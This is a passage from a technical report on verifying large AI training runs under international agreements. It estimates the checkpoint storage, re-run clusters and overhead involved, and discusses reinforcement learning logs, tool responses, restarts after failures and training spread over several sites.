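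Choosing suspicious steps to re-run can reduce recomputation, but only if the cheating affects the signals the Prover reports. Xia and colleagues ranked training steps by changes in the loss and the size of the weight updates. In tests on a model with 7 billion weights, the highest-ranked steps included 9 of 15 steps with a false learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. They then chose sample sizes that gave at least a 90% chance of drawing an altered step, and timed the audits on a model with 1.5 billion weights. The audits took 49% and 67% less time than random draws in two learning-rate cases, but 38% more for the skipped updates. They set these sample sizes using knowledge of which steps they had altered, which a real Verifier would not have.

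### Deleting checkpoints during the run

The developer could keep far fewer files if it learned during training which checkpoints had been drawn and deleted the others, as in SciCheck. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, this cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. The largest physics network would otherwise have needed 3.8 gigabytes.

In the original scheme, the developer commits after every pass through the data. A large language model may go through most of its data only once, so its developer would have to commit more often. In the example, the developer could save 100,000 checkpoints and commit after every thousand. It would hold at most 14 petabytes of recent checkpoints, plus about 0.8 petabytes for the 29 segments drawn over the whole run. That is about a hundredth of the storage needed to keep every checkpoint. The segments would have to be drawn independently of one another.

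Deletion would also prevent the Verifier from re-examining a segment that later looks suspicious, or from applying a better test to it in a few years. The memorization tests need checkpoints from every segment, so the cluster would have to run the tests before each deletion. They would use 1.3% of the training compute, which would occupy about 1,300 chips throughout the run.

The weight snapshots cause another problem, because an inspector may read a chip's log weeks after the developer deleted the checkpoints around a snapshot. The developer could avoid this by permanently keeping every hundredth checkpoint, which takes another 14 petabytes. The cluster could then reach any snapshot by re-running at most 14 days of training. This combination would need about 29 petabytes in total, or roughly €500,000 worth of drives, but nobody has tried it on a large run.

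### A cluster that can hold the model

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 175 of them could barely hold one checkpoint. Training also needs memory for the gradients and the intermediate results of each layer, so a more realistic minimum is about 250 chips. On 250 chips, re-running one of the 100,000 segments takes 14 hours.

The chips also need fast connections, because they constantly exchange parts of the computation. In Shavit's comparison, an H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other chips, while a gaming card can exchange only 64. A cluster of cheap gaming cards would therefore be a poor substitute.

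A single chip could in principle do all the work sequentially, as with OPEN-1B. But if each step in the example processes 16 million tokens, one step would take an H100 almost three days, even if the chip could fetch weights from disk without delay. Each of the 100,000 segments contains about 52 such steps.

A small cluster also has to reproduce how the large one divided the work. Suppose the developer's 100,000 chips form 400 groups of 250, each holding a copy of the model and processing 1/400 of the batch. A neutral cluster of 1,000 chips can fit only four groups at a time, so it has to process the 400 shares in 100 rounds. It then has to add the gradients in the original order, because a different order changes the rounding. The transcript must specify the groups, how the model was divided within each group, and the order of the sums. The cluster also needs the same versions of the training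 and communication software.

Shavit suggests a separate neutral cluster for each type of training chip, and warns that such clusters may be hard to maintain. At $30,000 per H100, the price Baker and colleagues use, the chips for a cluster of 1,000 would cost $30 million, or 1% of the price of the developer's 100,000. Money is therefore probably a smaller problem than the variety of hardware. Each new generation of chips would need a new cluster, and the old clusters would have to stay in service as long as the Verifier might want to check earlier runs.

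Choi and colleagues point out that a Verifier may be unable to obtain the hardware if it is specialized, proprietary or too expensive. If the company being checked designs its own chips and does not sell them, the Verifier would have to get them from that company. The Verifier could pick chips at random from the company's data centers, but would still depend on the company's design. Software that gives bit-for-bit identical results on every chip would solve this, but it would slow down the company's whole training run.

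Shavit also looks for checks that don't need a large cluster. The Verifier might ask the Prover for extra information that only an authentic run could supply, such as more closely spaced checkpoints whose loss falls steadily. A small neutral cluster could then measure the loss at each checkpoint, which takes much less computing than training. A falling loss is weaker evidence than a re-run, so this check would work best for deciding which parts of the training to re-run.

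### Adding up the overhead

Shavit lists three ongoing costs: pauses in training to save checkpoints and snapshots, storage, and the computing power for the checks. The table gives a rough estimate for the example, as a share of the training cost.

| Cost | 1,000 checkpoints, all kept | 100,000 checkpoints, all kept | 100,000 checkpoints, most deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 0.1% | 8% | 0.2% |
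| Re-running 29 segments | 2.9% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Pauses for checkpoints | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Pauses for chip snapshots | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Memorization tests | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Deterministic software | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Total | 7.5% | 13% | 5.5% |

The estimate assumes that every checkpoint or snapshot stops the run for one second, and that each chip takes a snapshot every 100 days on average. It compares the price of the drives with four years of depreciation on chips costing $30,000 each, treating euros and dollars as equal. If the developer could reuse the drives soon after the run, the storage cost would fall from 8% to about 1%.

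All three totals lie between the 1% overhead that Shavit thought developers would accept and the 20% he expected them to resist. The lowest total exceeds 1% mainly because of overhead that does not depend on the number of checkpoints. Some of this overhead could be reduced. For example, Xia and colleagues write checkpoints to disk while training continues, which shortens the pauses. The estimate leaves out guards, inspections and the time engineers spend making the software repeatable.

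Shavit expects the costs to grow roughly in proportion to the computing power used for training, but storage would grow faster than that if the neutral cluster stayed the same size. In his projections, a model with ten trillion weights takes about 100 times as much compute to train as one with a trillion. Each checkpoint would be ten times as large. If the same cluster still had to re-run a segment in 3.5 hours, the training run would need 100 times as many checkpoints and therefore 1,000 times the storage. To avoid this, a Verifier has to enlarge the cluster along with the models it checks or leave more of the recomputation to the Prover.

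### Reinforcement learning

These calculations assume that the data exist before training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own data during the run. It attempts a task, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempt, and a training step makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The updated model then makes the next attempts.

The seed rule and early commitments to the data therefore do not work for reinforcement learning, and Shavit sees no obvious way to adapt the commitments. If reinforcement learning took a fifth of the compute in the example, these defences would leave 10²⁶ FLOP of training uncovered, which is ten times the amount at which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

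The cluster can still repeat the learning steps if the developer saves the attempts and their scores. It can treat them like any other training data and check that, starting from one checkpoint, training on them produces the next. At eight bytes per token, a log of a trillion generated tokens would take 8 terabytes, less than one checkpoint.

The harder task is to check that the model wrote the attempts. Without this check, a developer could train on forbidden texts and record them as the model's own work. The developer must also log the tasks, the version of the weights that produced each attempt, the random numbers and the grader. If the grader is a model that learns during the run, it needs its own transcript.

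The cluster could then regenerate a sample of the attempts, but a tiny rounding difference can change the rest of a text. Suppose the program writes "yes" if a random number is below the probability of "yes", and "no" otherwise. If the random number is 0.6000, and the developer's chip computes a probability of 0.6001 while the cluster computes 0.5999, the chip writes "yes" and the cluster writes "no". Every later word may then differ, although both machines ran the program correctly.

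Instead, the cluster can read the recorded attempt and compute the probability of each token given the recorded text before it. It then checks whether the recorded random number would have led to that token, allowing for close calls like the one above. Reading a finished text takes about a third as much computation as training on it. Baker and colleagues think that hardware randomness in finished models can be controlled with little overhead, which would make close calls rare or eliminate them.

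Even with a perfect match, the Prover could have generated many attempts at each task and trained only on those that push the model in a direction the Prover wants to hide. The record must therefore include the discarded attempts and the rule for discarding them. Compute accounting could limit the number of unreported attempts, but it would not detect a small number of them.

Baker and colleagues describe a way to establish when a computation took place, which would be useful here. The Verifier would regularly send the Prover a new random number that it must use in generating the next attempts, so the Prover could not have generated them earlier. If the Prover also had to commit to the attempts shortly afterwards, it would have little time to search for ones that fit a false history. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking that the data does not come from a process that makes such forgeries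 easy. Nobody has shown how well either idea would work.

### Generation and learning out of step

The order of events can also depend on how fast each chip works. *RollVerify* (2026), a paper on making reinforcement learning more efficient, describes systems in which the same chips alternate between generating attempts and learning from them. When a long attempt is unfinished at the end of a round, a later version of the model may continue it, so a single text can contain parts written by several versions. In fully asynchronous systems, one group of chips generates attempts while another trains the model, and neither waits for the other.

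A re-run cannot recreate this timing, so it has to follow a log. The developer must record which model version generated each part of an attempt and which attempts had arrived by each training step. The cluster also needs the weights of every version that generated part of an attempt. At two bytes per weight, one version of a trillion-weight model takes 2 terabytes, so 10,000 versions would take 20 petabytes. Alternatively, the cluster can recompute a version from the nearest checkpoint.

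Snapshots can help test the log. Shavit notes that the firmware could also copy the weights on chips that are only running a model, and the Verifier could check these copies in much the same way. A snapshot would then show which version of the model a generating chip held at a certain moment, but not why one attempt arrived before another. A Prover could therefore choose the order deliberately and blame a slow chip. The rules could limit this by capping how old an attempt may be when the model learns from it.

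### Tools and outside services

During an attempt, a model may run a program, search the web or query another company's model. The neutral cluster has no internet connection, and by the time of the check a web page may have changed or a service may have closed. The developer therefore has to save every request and response so that the re-run can use the saved responses.

This makes the learning steps repeatable but does not prove that the responses are genuine, since a Prover could invent a search result containing forbidden text. For tools that run inside the data center, such as a program that tests code, the developer can save the whole program and its files. The cluster can then rerun it if the result does not depend on the time of day or outside data.

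Responses from outside the data center need other evidence. Baker and colleagues propose that the Prover trace samples of its data to their origin, for example by showing where they appear in a public dataset or by having a third party confirm that it supplied them. An outside service could also sign its responses. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed could show that a response entered the data center at the recorded time, but not whether it came from a real website or from a server that the Prover had set up elsewhere. Baker and colleagues also warn that the Prover may have compromised the supposed source.

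### Restarts after failures

With 100,000 chips, some will fail during a run of several months. The developer then replaces them, loads the last checkpoint and continues. If it saves a checkpoint every 3.5 hours, it loses an average of 1.75 hours of work per failure.

Those lost hours do not lead to the final model, but they still appear in the chips' logs. If each chip takes 0.1 snapshots a day, the 100,000 chips log about 730 snapshots in 1.75 hours. An honest developer that recorded only the successful continuation might be unable to explain these snapshots, so it has to record the abandoned stretch too. If the training is bitwise reproducible and the developer repeats the same batches, the continuation passes through the same weights, and its record also accounts for the old snapshots. If the developer skips a batch that it blames for the failure, the two stretches differ.

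For each restart, the log should contain the checkpoint, the last step before the failure, any change in the data or settings, and the new division of work if fewer chips remained.

The Verifier may never find out whether a failure was real. A developer could stop the run on purpose, try several continuations and keep the one it likes best. A developer can have good reasons to do this openly, such as recovering from a sudden rise in the loss, but a dishonest developer could do it to find a training history that suits it. The snapshots and compute accounting should reveal long undeclared attempts, but short ones could look like ordinary repairs.

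### Training at several sites

A run can also span several data centers. Shavit's framework still applies if each of them uses monitored chips, but the developer has to combine their work in one transcript. When the sites exchange gradients after every step, they behave like one large cluster, and the developer has to record which site supplied which part of each gradient sum.

Sites can also train separately for a while and then average their weights. In the toy model, one site could use batch A to move *w* from 1 to 1.6 while another uses batch B to move it from 1 to 1.9, giving an average of 1.75. The cluster can check each site's step separately and then check the average, so it can divide the re-run into smaller pieces. But the developer needs a checkpoint for each site whenever the sites' weights or optimizer states differ. With four sites, one complete set of checkpoints for the trillion-weight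 model would take 56 terabytes.

If contributions arrive late or a site drops out, the log must show which contributions the average included. It must also account for each contribution with a transcript from the site that made it. Otherwise, a Prover could bring in weights trained on forbidden data at an undeclared site and report them as an ordinary update.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that such methods will let many data centers function as one, and that a state hiding a large run might spread it over sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Inspectors may therefore have to monitor fairly small facilities. The paper also proposes limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but an external link that is fast enough for text and too slow for the gradients of a large training run. This would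 make undeclared training across groups inefficient, though training methods that exchange less data could make this limit less effective.

### The distance from tested models to the largest ones

Experiments with re-runs have used much smaller models than the example:

| What researchers repeated | Largest model | Extent of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Random segments in SciCheck | 500,000 weights | 10 segments of 50 steps per run |
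| GPT-2 segments with and without undeclared data | 124 million | Segments of 1,000 steps |
| Single steps of OPEN-1B | 1.61 billion | Steps from a complete training run |
| Random updates in *Training Witnesses* | 2.02 billion | 1% of updates |
| The same training on AMD and Nvidia chips | 8 billion | 200 steps |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 14 billion | 2,100 steps over several models |

The trillion-weight model has about 620 times as many weights as OPEN-1B and 71 times as many as the largest model in the table. The 71-fold figure understates the gap because the LoRA experiment trained only a small set of added weights. The gap in computation is even wider, since just one of the example's 100,000 segments takes about 770 times as much computation as Choi and colleagues' entire GPT-2 run.

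DeepSeek's deterministic training software is a step towards closing this gap, but repeating a computation on one's own cluster is easier than having outsiders repeat it on a smaller one. The replay experiments by Choi, Nguyen, Xia and their colleagues, and those in *OVIG*, also used data that existed before training, so they do not test the records needed for reinforcement learning.

A test between these scales would be affordable. Suppose a developer trained a model with 100 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens and saved 10,000 checkpoints. Each checkpoint would take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits in the memory of 18 H100s. An outside group with 64 H100s running at 40% of full speed could re-run a segment in about 80 minutes. Shavit encourages companies to publish hashed transcripts and help one another verify them. A company that did this for a model this size could find out whether a small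 cluster can reproduce the work of a much larger one before any agreement depends on it.
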